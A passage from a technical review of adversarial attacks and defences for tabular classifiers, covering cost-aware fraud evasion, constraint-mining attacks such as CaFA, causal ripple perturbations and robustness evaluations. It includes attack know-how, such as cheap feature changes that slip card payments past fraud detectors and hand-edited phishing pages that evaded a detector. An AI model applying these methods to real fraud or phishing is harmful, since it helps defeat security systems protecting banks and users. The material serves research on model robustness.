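The rise from 34.7% to 43.0% is a real improvement, because both figures refer to the same region. The jump from 34.7% to 80.2%, which Erdemir and colleagues also present as better certification, comes from changing the region while keeping the same model. For the two correlated features above, a Mahalanobis region covers 44% of the area of a uniform region with the same $\varepsilon$. A certificate for a smaller region is easier to obtain and rules out fewer attacks.

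The other method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to a record many times and takes the most common prediction. With uniform noise, it certified 51.0% of records for the uniform model and 61.8% for the Mahalanobis model. With noise that followed the correlations, the figures rose to 66.5% and 90.1%, though these again describe a different region.

### What people notice in a record

Another reason to change the budget is to describe what a person checking the record would notice. Ballet and colleagues designed the LowProFool attack in 2019 with this in mind. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, give its objective as

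$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}}\ \lVert (x_{\text{adv}}-x)\odot v\rVert_p^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_{\text{adv}})\ne f(x)$$

where $v$ holds the absolute correlation of each feature with the label. Suppose that income has a correlation of 0.5 with repayment, and the length of time at an address has a correlation of 0.1. Moving the second feature by 5 then counts the same as moving income by 1.

This is the reverse of Erdemir and colleagues' weighting, which lets income change five times as much as time at the address. LowProFool assumes that an expert watches the important features, so an attacker should avoid changing them, whereas the defenders' budget assumes that the attacker will change whatever affects the decision most. LowProFool's assumption is of little use to a bank that relies on automatic checks, but a bank whose staff read every application may need it.

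He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, break noticeability down into seven properties. Four have formulas:

- Proximity is the distance between the original and altered records.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance of the change.
- Sensitivity divides each numeric change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so changes to features that rarely vary count for more.

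The other three need knowledge of the subject: immutable features should keep their values, altered values should be possible, and related features should agree. He and colleagues took these properties from earlier research and did not test whether people notice the changes.

LowProFool was tested on two medical datasets because it handles only numerical features. In one diabetes record, it raised glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1. The Carlini–Wagner image attack changed the same prediction with a glucose of 136 and a body mass index of 43.2. LowProFool therefore produced the less plausible patient, although it is designed to be inconspicuous. It gave a second patient the same glucose and body mass index as the first, which suggests that the attack overshot and stopped only at the edge of the allowed range.

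DeepFool can change one feature without propagating the change to a related one. In a record from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, it lowered a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age category at "Greater than 45". It also raised his number of prior offences from 0 to 38 and changed his race. In another record, the age category changed to match the new age, but He et al. attribute this to coincidence because the attack has no rule connecting the two columns.

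### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He et al.) extended the comparison to 11 datasets and four models: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers. It used five image attacks and a random-noise baseline, but left out LowProFool and tested no defences.

FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD without the random start, often fooled the models but moved records far from their originals. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest successful change, stayed closer. A record counts as an outlier here if its Mahalanobis distance from its original exceeds a statistical threshold, so the measure again describes the change rather than the finished record. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, nearly every record from FGSM, PGD and BIM was an outlier, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for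 Carlini–Wagner.

To rank the attacks, He and colleagues combined the four measures into one score. DeepFool ranked highest because, by this score, most of its results were both effective and hard to notice. Carlini–Wagner changes were also hard to notice but often failed to fool the model.

However, one good result can hide three bad ones, because the score is a harmonic mean, which the smallest value dominates, and low values are good here. He and colleagues had chosen the harmonic mean so that a weakness on any one measure would show. Suppose an attack changes every feature and makes every record an outlier, scoring 1 on both sparsity and deviation. If it scores 0.5 on proximity and 0.01 on sensitivity, the harmonic mean is 0.04, well below the 0.181 limit He and colleagues use for calling an attack imperceptible.

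The benchmark also doesn't check whether an altered record is possible. Against neural networks, PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns, whereas BIM changed almost none. He et al. attribute this difference to PGD's projection, but its random start is a simpler explanation. The random start adds noise to every column, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 cancels the noise in about half of them. The remaining columns would hold fractions that don't correspond to any category.

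### What an attack costs and what it earns

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that noticeability is the right limit at all. It is unclear whether anyone would notice a payment of \$201 instead of \$200, or an iPhone instead of an Android phone. A fraudster who gets \$2,000 past a detector has succeeded even if the change was obvious. They propose limiting what the attacker spends:

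$$\max_{x'} \mathbf{1}[F(x')\ne y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the model's decision and $c$ is the total cost in dollars of turning record $x$ into $x'$, summed over the changed features. Training for the cost-aware spam trees instead limited each feature separately.

A fixed budget ignores the size of the prize. Kireev and colleagues therefore define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least $\tau$. If the attack cannot alter the gain $g(x)$, each record gets its own budget:

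$$c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

A thief who insists on a profit of \$50 would spend up to \$150 to disguise a payment of \$200, and up to \$1,950 for one of \$2,000.

### Searching a graph of records

To find attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat every possible record as a point in a graph. A line joins two records that differ in one feature, and its length is the price of that change. Numeric features can take only values on a grid. The search then works as follows:

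1. Start from the original record and list every record one change away.
2. Discard those that exceed the budget.
3. Ask the model to score the rest.
4. Move to the record with the largest improvement in score per dollar.
5. Repeat until the model's decision changes or no affordable move remains.

In one cost model for card payments in the IEEE-CIS dataset, changing the device type costs \$0.10, the email domain \$0.20, and the type of payment card \$20. Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 0.80, and scores above 0.50 raise an alarm. Changing the device lowers the score by 0.05, the email by 0.04, and the card by 0.35. A greedy search that picks the largest reduction per dollar changes the device first, then the email, then the card. It spends \$20.30, although changing the card alone would have worked for \$20.

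Across all models, the search found attacks with a median cost equal to the minimum possible and an average cost 1.8 times the minimum, with a few outliers above 100 times. The attack needs only the model's scores, so it also works on XGBoost.

The search fooled logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet on an average of 45.3% of correctly classified payments with a budget of \$10, and 56.6% with \$30. A new card costs more than \$10, so attacks with the smaller budget could change only the device and the email, for at most 30 cents. On TabNet, a successful attack earned an average of \$125.

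### Making training fast enough

A single attack may need thousands of model evaluations and take seconds, and training would need thousands of attacks on each pass through the data. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the graph with a continuous space in which PGD can work.

Categories become one-hot columns, and the attack may use fractions. The relaxed cost of changing a category is

$$\bar c = c_{\min}\cdot\tfrac12\lVert \bar x-\bar x'\rVert_1$$

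where $c_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest switch, and $\bar x$ and $\bar x'$ are the columns before and after. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has the full price, and moving to (0.5, 0.5) has half. Numeric features have separate prices per unit for increases and decreases. After each gradient step, the projection finds the nearest point whose total cost is within the budget.

The relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the training region contains every attack that the attacker could afford. It also contains impossible attacks. For example, a budget of \$10 pays for half a switch to another card type, which no attacker can make. Training with budgets of \$1, \$3 and \$10 therefore gives different models, even though a real attacker could make the same changes with any of those budgets.

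The method can handle some prices that are not linear. In one credit-scoring example, a borrower pays \$10,000 to share the account of someone with a perfect score of 1, which moves the borrower's score halfway to 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 then has the same price as going from 0.90 to 0.95. Taking the logarithm of the distance from 1 turns each payment into a step of equal length:

$$c(x,x') = 10{,}000\,\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

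### Does the defence beat leaving features out?

Kireev and colleagues compare each defended model with an undefended model and with one that omits every feature the attacker can change. The second model is immune to these attacks, so a useful defence has to be more accurate than that model.

| Accuracy | Twitter bots | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
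| Changeable features left out | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter bot dataset, leaving out the features lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so adversarial training can add almost nothing. The researchers trained defences only for the other two datasets, which cover card payments and about 300,000 home-loan applications. They used TabNet because the method needs gradients.

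On card payments, training with a cost budget worked as long as the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. Training with a \$30 budget, though, lowered accuracy so much that leaving out the three features was better. Every change the attacker can make costs \$20.30 in total, so a model trained with that budget has to resist them all and can hardly use those features.

On home loans, cost-limited training gave little protection against attackers who weighed cost against profit, and at one setting it increased their profit. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, and average profits on undefended models were between \$400,000 and \$600,000. An attacker who can gain that much will spend far more than a fixed budget of a few thousand dollars.

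At a given accuracy, models trained with a separate budget for each loan consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than the cost-trained models did. Even when the defender tolerated a profit of \$1 million, and so trained only against attacks on the very largest loans, this training cut the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Against attackers with a fixed budget, neither kind of training was always better.

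None of these experiments includes standard adversarial training with an $\ell_p$ budget, so the results support matching the budget to each record's value but do not show how much pricing changes in dollars improves on an ordinary distance. The advantage also depends on the attacker being unable to change the gain. When the researchers let attackers alter the amount of a payment, training still helped, but training for a stronger defence no longer reliably made models more robust.

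The defender also has to guess the prices. Kireev and colleagues took some from darknet markets and made up others for illustration, such as \$1,000 for a fake diploma. If a guess is too low, the model loses some accuracy unnecessarily, and if it is too high, training leaves out some attacks that the attacker can afford.

### Typical changes and affordable changes

A correlation budget is based on the people in the table and a cost budget on what the attacker must spend, so the two can rank the same changes in opposite order. Typing a false income into a loan form costs nothing, but with the correlation of 0.9 above, a change of one standard deviation has a squared Mahalanobis length of 5.26. Actually raising both income and savings by one standard deviation is expensive, yet the squared length is only 1.05. A defender who trains with the Mahalanobis budget therefore prepares mainly for the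 expensive change and may miss the free one. The correlation budget makes more sense if the lender also checks applications for unusual combinations, because a false income without matching savings could then get the attacker caught.

Neither budget reliably propagates a change in one feature to the features that depend on it. Spam detectors often use an account's number of followers, the number of accounts it follows, and the ratio of the first to the second. Following 100 more accounts halves the ratio for an account that follows 100, but hardly affects it for one that follows 10,000. A single covariance matrix describes the same average relationship for both accounts. The matrix is also symmetric, so it cannot represent that changing a cause affects its result but not the reverse.

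Exact sums cause a different problem. If total debt always equals mortgage plus card debt, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding a small number to its diagonal fixes this and gives any change that breaks the sum a very large length, which is what a defender wants. The pseudo-inverse, a common substitute, instead gives length zero to a change that raises the total by 1 and lowers both debts by 1, so the attack could break the sum without using any of its perturbation budget.

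Kireev and colleagues largely avoid dependent features. They dropped three columns from the Twitter data because they could not recalculate them without the original tweets, and they treat the remaining changeable features as independent. Some dependence remains in the home-loan data. Three of its columns show whether an applicant's registered, home and work regions differ, one column for each pair. A record with a difference in exactly one column is impossible, because two regions that both match the third must match each other. The attack can still produce such a record at a cost of \$100.

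The prices can also be wrong when one action changes several columns. Moving to another region may change two of an applicant's columns at once, and the model charges \$200 even though a single false address might be enough. In the card data, an attacker can change the card type for \$20 without changing the features that depend on the old card's history. Feedzai's cost table avoids both mistakes by charging for the thief's action and then updating the features that follow from it, but this requires software that can compute those features.

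## Mined rules: finding constraints in the data and using them for defence

Feedzai could propagate a change across a payment's features because its own engineers had written the formulas. An outside tester often has only the table, with no list of rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for this situation. The attack searches the data for combinations of values that almost never occur, then tries to avoid them in the records it alters.

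### A rule about two records

CaFA's rules are denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that may not all hold at once for a pair of records. Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, give an example from a table of 15 taxpayers. Within a state, nobody may earn more than someone else and pay the same tax or less:

$$\neg\big(\text{State}_1=\text{State}_2\ \wedge\ \text{Income}_1>\text{Income}_2\ \wedge\ \text{Tax}_1\le\text{Tax}_2\big)$$

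Two of the taxpayers are Sam and Gary:

| | State | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Washington | 49,000 | 6,800 |
| Gary | Washington | 50,000 | 7,200 |

Suppose an attack raises Sam's income to 55,000 and leaves the tax unchanged. Sam and Gary live in the same state, and Sam now earns more but pays less tax. All three conditions hold, so the altered record breaks the rule. Raising Sam's tax above 7,200 would repair it. Jeff, who also lives in Washington, earns 56,000 and pays 7,800, so Sam's tax must also stay below 7,800. A tax formula would give one exact amount, whereas these comparisons allow any amount between 7,200 and 7,800.

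The rule also doesn't specify which feature to change. Moving Sam to Illinois would satisfy it too, because the two Illinois residents in the table earn less than 55,000 and pay 5,000 each. Repairing a record with mined rules therefore propagates changes much less precisely than recalculating an instalment does.

### How CaFA works

1. Mine the rules. A program called FastADC searches the training data for denial constraints that at most 1% of record pairs break.
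2. Keep the best 5,000, favouring short rules with broad support and few exceptions. Attach one training record to each for comparison. With Gary attached, the tax rule becomes "a Washington resident who earns more than 50,000 pays more than 7,200 in tax".
3. Alter the record with TabPGD, a version of PGD that treats each feature according to its type, until the model gets it wrong.
4. Freeze the feature that contributes least to the attack and run TabPGD again. Repeat up to 30 times, so that few features change.
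5. If the result breaks a mined rule, pass it to Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas.

TabPGD moves numeric features by

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\alpha R_i\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and $R_i$ is the feature's range, so a step covers the same fraction of every range. It rounds features that have to be whole numbers. For a category, it adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and picks the option with the highest total, which keeps the one-hot columns valid.

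The attack can change each numerical feature by up to one thirtieth of its range. If ages run from 20 to 80, it can change an age by up to two years. Categorical features have no such limit, so the same attack could change a person's recorded status from student to pensioner.

To decide which feature to freeze, CaFA multiplies each feature's change by its gradient and divides the result by the feature's range. In the last step, the solver may change only some of the features, starting with those that satisfy the fewest rules. CaFA searches for the smallest number of features that makes a repair possible, up to half of them. The solver doesn't use the model's output, so a repaired record may no longer fool the model.

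### Results on three datasets

Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked neural networks trained to predict whether a website is phishing or legitimate (10,000 websites), whether a bank client will buy a product (45,000 clients) and whether a person's income is high (32,500 people from a census). The table shows the share of 1,000 test records on which each attack succeeded, averaged over three runs. "Feasible" here means obeying the 5,000 mined rules.

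| | Phishing | Bank | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA before the solver: fools the model | 94.0% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| CaFA before the solver: fools the model and is feasible | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| CaFA after the solver: fools the model and is feasible | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| MOEVA: fools the model and is feasible | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CPGD: fools the model and is feasible | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
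| Features changed by CaFA | 3.1 of 10 | 4.1 of 11 | 3.2 of 13 |

The solver's repairs add 11 or 12 points on each dataset. On the bank and census data, about a third or more of the records still break a rule after repair. The freezing step hardly affects success on the bank and census data and lowers it by 8.5 points on phishing, but without it CaFA changes five to seven features.

The successful attacks changed 25% to 37% of the features. The paper's text gives 15% to 30%, which better matches the records before the solver altered them. On the phishing dataset, MOEVA changed fewer features than CaFA, 2.0 on average, but its largest change averaged 20% of a feature's range, compared with 2% for CaFA.

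CaFA is about as fast as PGD, and its solver takes up a notable part of the running time. Simpler checks take less time. Silva and colleagues found that enforcing data types and one-hot groups added little to an attack's running time.

### Accidents and exceptions

A mined rule may hold only by accident. Zhou, Han and Wan (2026), in *EviDC*, use a table of five employees in which nobody has a lower rank than a colleague who joined later. The rule fails as soon as the company hires a manager from outside. A tester still using it would then count a valid record as infeasible.

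Allowing a few exceptions makes rules less contrived. Two pairs of taxpayers break the tax rule above, and one pair includes someone called Julia. A program that allowed no exceptions would have to add conditions to the rule, such as that nobody involved is called Julia or lives in Illinois.

How exceptions are counted also matters. The tax rule fails for 2 of the table's 210 ordered pairs, or 0.95%, so it would just pass CaFA's limit of 1%. A more dependable rule, that a ZIP code belongs to only one state, fails for 7.6% of pairs and would not pass, because a single record combines Illinois with a Washington ZIP code and so conflicts with eight others. If the limit applied to the share of records that must be removed for a rule to hold, the tax rule would do worse than the ZIP code rule, at 13.3% against 6.7%.

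Even when few pairs break each rule, the exceptions add up over thousands of rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this on the bank data with rule sets of different sizes:

| Mined rules | Genuine records that obey them all | Deliberately broken records that the rules catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

With 5,000 rules, about one in nine genuine clients is wrongly classed as infeasible, and a quarter of the broken records still pass. In the census data, 15.3% of genuine records break a rule, as do 4.6% in the phishing data.

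To create the broken records, the researchers violated four rules that earlier work had identified by hand. One rule follows from logic, since a client the bank has never contacted cannot have a result from a previous campaign. Another requires every student to be single and no older than 35. A married student of 40 is unusual but possible, so even the rules used as the standard include one that merely happens to hold in the sample.

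The choice of rule set strongly affects how vulnerable a model looks. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate was about 78% with a small, weak set of rules and about 30% with the best set. The rate fell partly because the best set rules out impossible attacks and partly because it wrongly excludes some possible records.

### When there are too many rules to mine

Mining compares records in pairs, so the work grows with the square of the number of records. The bank data has about 39,000 training records, which make 1.5 billion ordered pairs.

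The number of possible rules grows even faster with the number of columns. A numeric feature allows six comparisons, such as "greater than" and "equal to", and a categorical feature allows two, so the 11 bank features give 50 comparisons. Each extra comparison doubles the number of ways to combine them. TabularBench's botnet data, with 756 features, could give more than 4,500 comparisons.

To keep the search manageable, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare each feature only with the same feature in another record. The mined rules therefore cannot directly capture that a web address has fewer digits than characters, and can only approximate this through comparisons with particular addresses. Zhou and colleagues still describe storing intermediate comparisons as the main bottleneck in mining. Their method speeds up updates by following only the comparisons that could break an existing rule.

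A generative network could replace explicit rules by learning what whole records look like, but Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of the records such networks generated broke the constraints.

### From a feasible record to a working website

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn CaFA's output into real websites. They took 11 phishing pages from a public archive, ran the attack on their features, and edited the pages by hand to match the result.

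For one page, the attack required making the address one character longer, with one digit fewer, and adding a function that sends email. The researchers put the function in code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and the detector missed it.

Six of the 11 pages (55%) evaded the detector in this way. But the mined rules did not help, as CaFA did at least as well without them by changing few features. The miner found coarse rules, such as the limit on digits, but missed subtler relationships between the proportions of different kinds of links. With only 11 pages the comparison is weak, but it is the only one here that tests mined rules against something an attacker would have to build.

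### Do learned rules protect a model?

If most altered records break the rules, the rules might protect a model. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, using network traffic and the same phishing features.

The learned rules come from a method that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible rule of a chosen form, deletes any rule that at least one real record breaks, and keeps the rest.

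The researchers chose the form of rule that restricts an attacker least. Each rule names one value for every feature, and a record has to match at least one of those values. This form can be very weak. Suppose the data has two protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services: SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both. One possible rule is "TCP or SSH", which a DNS request over UDP breaks. Real records break all six possible rules, so no rules are learned and SSH over UDP would be accepted.

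On the real data, which had more features, Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples PGD generated broke at least one rule. They then let a solver change up to a fifth of the features in each of these examples to make it obey the rules. On phishing, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy, and they concluded that constraints make models more robust.

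That figure includes both repaired records that no longer fooled the model and records that still broke a rule after the repair, all of which Sheatsley and colleagues counted as correctly classified. On the phishing data, the solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's examples, so much of the recovered accuracy may come from counting these failures as correct.

It also depends on the attack. The same researchers designed one that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

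CaFA did even better against rules of the same form. It produced records that followed the rules and fooled the model in 87.6% of cases on phishing, 87.8% on the bank data and 83.2% on the census data. The best result Sheatsley and colleagues had reported on phishing was 60%. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from using attacks that were bad at following rules, much as filtering made models look safe in FraudBench.

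Other attacks that respect constraints support the same conclusion. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an earlier study of network data from Sheatsley's group, reached 100% success for most of the inputs it attempted. It concluded that constraints were no real obstacle in the domains it covered. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) introduced an attack that, on Lending Club loans, followed six written relationships much more closely than CAPGD did and fooled the network equally well.

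### Rejecting records that break a rule

A defender could also use the rules as a filter and reject any record that breaks one. This would stop most of PGD's examples without changing the model, but it would not stop records that follow the rules and still fool the model. An anomaly detector has a similar weakness against attacks that keep causes and effects consistent.

The filter also rejects genuine records. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from training data alone, 1.7% of unaltered network records and 0.45% of unaltered phishing records in the test data broke them. If 100 of 10,000 records are careless attacks, a filter that catches 82% of such attacks and rejects 1.7% of genuine records would stop 82 attacks and 168 genuine records. The 5,000 rules mined for CaFA would reject several times as many genuine records.

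A filter's usefulness depends on where its rule comes from. Checking the loan-to-income ratio adds no protection, because the lender computes the ratio itself and an attacker cannot alter it directly. A check is more useful when the attacker enters both of the related values on a form, such as the number of open accounts and the total number of accounts. Statistical rules can catch suspicious combinations, but they also flag genuine records that are unusual, such as a married student of 40. Sending flagged records to a person for review would be safer than rejecting them automatically.

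Rules also go out of date. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest watching the share of records that break them, since a sudden rise may mean the data has changed. Deleting an outdated rule is easy, because new records will break it. Recovering a rule that an old record eliminated is harder, and requires a log of which record removed which rule.

The time needed to learn even these simple rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers reduced the network data from 41 features to 11. This lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70% before any attack.

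### Kernel machines under CaFA

A different kind of model might resist feasible attacks better. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, studied models that classify a record by its similarity to the training records:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar $x$ is to the training record $x_i$, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. A recursive feature machine (RFM) also learns which features should count most towards similarity.

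On images, kernel machines were usually more robust than ordinary neural networks, and sometimes more robust than adversarially trained ones. For tables, Yadav and colleagues used CaFA on phishing, bank and census data. These are the accuracies before the attack and after the solver's repair, with a budget of 3% of each feature's range:

| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel machine | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|
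| Phishing | 94.8 → 38.1% | 92.6 → 36.8% | 95.2 → 56.4% |
| Bank | 87.8 → 80.8% | 89.7 → 85.6% | 89.7 → 66.2% |
| Census | 84.3 → 61.3% | 72.4 → 45.4% | 80.8 → 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues write that kernel machines are more robust on the phishing and bank data, but a different kernel machine is best on each. The RFM is the most robust model on the phishing data and the least robust on the bank data, where the plain kernel machine is best. On the census data, the neural network is the most robust by a wide margin.

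The accuracies under attack cover only the records that obey the mined rules, which may be a different set for each model. Accuracy can therefore rise under attack. With a budget of 1%, the neural network's accuracy on the bank data rose from 87.8% to 90.3% after TabPGD, before the solver's repair. An attack that makes a correctly classified record infeasible removes it from the count, so a model's score also depends on which records drop out.

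Accuracy also overstates the performance of models that mostly predict the larger class, as it did for TabNet on the loan data. Always predicting that class would be about 88% accurate on the bank data, which matches the neural network, and about 75% accurate on the census data, which is higher than the plain kernel machine's 72.4%.

Yadav and colleagues developed a way to adversarially train kernel machines by penalising large gradients, but they report results for it only on images. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not train against CaFA. They consider adversarial training the most natural defence, but it would require running the attack on every batch of training data, and they expect that to be too slow unless the repair step becomes faster or looser.

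## Learned dependencies: changes that spread from cause to effect

A mined rule can show that an altered record is impossible, but it seldom shows what values the other features should have instead. A model trained on the table can estimate those values. For example, it can predict an applicant's savings from their new income, and the attacker can write the prediction into the record. This is most useful when the attacker does not know the formula behind a feature, or when the table lacks some of the formula's inputs.

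### Updating features by regression

For each dependent feature, Itzhakev and colleagues train a regression model on unaltered records to predict that feature from all the other features. Whenever an attack changes a record, the model's new prediction replaces the dependent feature's value.

They applied this to records of 83,978 intensive-care patients and updated four features. Two describe the diagnosis in a clinical scoring system, and the table lacks some of that system's inputs. The other two are the highest and lowest values of a blood-pressure measurement on the first day. The method assumes that the four features do not depend on each other, but the lowest blood pressure can never exceed the highest. Because a separate model predicts each feature, the predictions can violate this constraint.

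Regression can also erase what is unusual about a person. Suppose people who earn 40,000 typically have savings of 20,000, and people who earn 50,000 have 26,000. A retired applicant earns 40,000 and has saved 300,000. If an attack raises the income to 50,000, a model that predicts savings from income will cut the savings to about 26,000. Adding the difference of 6,000 to the applicant's savings, giving 306,000, would make more sense.

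### Comparing a record with the class it imitates

Itzhakev and colleagues ran seven attacks against four kinds of tree model. Two of them, HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, query the target repeatedly. The boundary attack starts from a record that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original record. The other five are transfer attacks, which fool a neural network and then send the result to the target. They change two features at a time, plus one correlated feature. One transfer attack picks the two features at random, and the other four pick those that matter most to a tree model.

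To measure coherence, the researchers trained a separate anomaly detector on each class and compared every altered record with the class the model had assigned to it. If an attack causes the model to classify a patient who died as a survivor, the detector compares the record with those of real survivors. One of the detectors was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. It flagged 3% to 4% of genuine patient records. The table gives the ranges over the four target models on the intensive-care data.

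| Attack | Success rate | Queries to the target | Successful records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 99–100% | 900–3,500 | 95–97% |
| HopSkipJump | 98–99% | about 120,000 | 20–30% |
| Transfer, random features | 8–21% | 1 | 50–65% |
| Transfer, important features | 16–49% | 1 | under 30% |

The researchers ran all seven attacks only with the regression models, so the benefit of regression is unknown. Regression was clearly not enough for the boundary attack. Correcting four features does little for a record if the attack has distorted many of the others.

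A second measure uses Shapley values, which describe how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. It flags a record if any of these values lies outside the range for genuine records of the assigned class. On a dataset of video broadcasts, this flagged 87.6% of successful HopSkipJump attacks on a random forest, whereas ranges based on all classes together flagged none. Narrower ranges can also flag more genuine records, and Itzhakev and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this comparison.

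They did not train a model on any of these attacks, but they warn that a defender who trains against query-based attacks may leave gaps, because transfer attacks often produce more coherent records.

### Spreading a change through a causal graph

A regression model can predict causes from effects as easily as effects from causes. In the weather data described earlier, it would lower a station's altitude if the temperature were raised, even though heating a station does not change its altitude.

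Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, avoid this by treating a change as an amount added to one variable in a structural causal model. In their example, a person's savings equal income plus a personal amount. Adding 1 to income raises both features by 1, while adding 1 to savings leaves income unchanged. Their budget limits the size of the added amounts and does not count the changes that follow from them.

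Letting a change spread can make an attack fail, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, show with a linear model. Suppose a model detects fever from a skin thermometer, whose reading also rises with the temperature of the room. The equation for the reading is

$$\text{reading} = b\cdot\text{room} + c\cdot\text{fever} + \text{noise}$$

A model trained on both columns learns to subtract the effect of the room. If the reading has weight $w$, the room temperature gets weight $-bw$. Raising only the room column by $\eta$ shifts the prediction by $-bw\eta$, which may be enough to hide a fever. Heating the room itself by $\eta$ also raises the reading by $b\eta$, which adds $bw\eta$ to the prediction and cancels the shift. An attacker can still fool the model by altering the reading directly.

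Cai and colleagues also rule out changes to the causes of the label, because these change the correct answer. For example, giving a patient an infection is not an attack on a fever detector, because the infection can cause a real fever. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) makes a similar distinction for car insurance, where a customer might get a better risk score by switching to a minivan without becoming less of a risk.

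### How LCSA learns the graph

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, combine learned dependencies with causal direction. Their likelihood-constrained structural attack (LCSA) first learns a set of structural causal models from the table:

1. Draw ten random samples of the training records, one for each causal model.
2. In each model, train a small neural network for every feature to predict it from its parents.
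3. At the same time, learn which features are parents. A matrix $W$ holds a weight for every possible arrow from one feature to another, and a penalty keeps most of the weights small.
4. Add a second penalty that rules out cycles, so that no feature can end up as its own ancestor.
5. Keep the largest tenth of the weights as arrows and discard the rest.
6. Measure how far each numeric feature usually lies from its prediction.

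The penalty on cycles is

$$-\log\det(I - W\odot W)$$

where $W\odot W$ contains the squares of the weights. With two features, and weights $a$ for the arrow from the first to the second and $b$ for the arrow back, this equals $-\log(1-a^2b^2)$. It is zero if either arrow is missing and positive if both are present.

Step 5 fixes the number of arrows in advance, whatever the data looks like. For 28 loan features it would keep about 78.

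### The ripple equation

LCSA then chooses a push $\nu_j$ for each feature and works out the total change $\delta_j$, starting with features that have no parents and moving down the graph:

$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(f_j^{(m)}(\tilde x_{\text{parents}}) - f_j^{(m)}(x_{\text{parents}})\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of causal models, $f_j^{(m)}$ is model $m$'s prediction of feature $j$, and $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the values before and after the attack. The second term, the ripple, adds only the difference between two predictions, so the retired applicant would keep the 300,000 in savings and gain 6,000.

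Zhou and colleagues test the method on artificial data with known equations. In one test, called the chain, the equations without noise are

$$x_2 = 2x_1,\qquad x_3 = x_2 + 0.5x_1,\qquad x_4=\tanh(x_3)$$

The function $\tanh$ flattens out towards 1 as its input grows. The table shows several changes to one record, assuming that LCSA has learned the equations perfectly.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
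|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.762 |
| Push $x_1$ by 0.1, with ripple | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.848 |
| Change $x_2$ alone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.762 |
| Push $x_2$ by 0.2, with ripple | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.834 |

If changes spread from cause to effect, changing $x_1$ leaves every equation true, and changing $x_2$ breaks only its own equation, $x_2 = 2x_1$. If $x_2$ changes alone, the equation for $x_3$ also fails, because $x_3$ should now be 1.2.

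The ripple also improves the attack's sense of direction. The gradient for a push on $x_1$ includes everything that follows from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \nu_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} + 2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} + 2.5\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_3} + 1.05\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_4}$$

If the target model ignores $x_1$ and relies on $x_3$, an ordinary gradient gives no reason to change $x_1$, but a gradient computed through the learned dependencies does. CAPGD, the loan attack that repairs records by formula, does not account for this effect because it chooses a direction before repairing the record.

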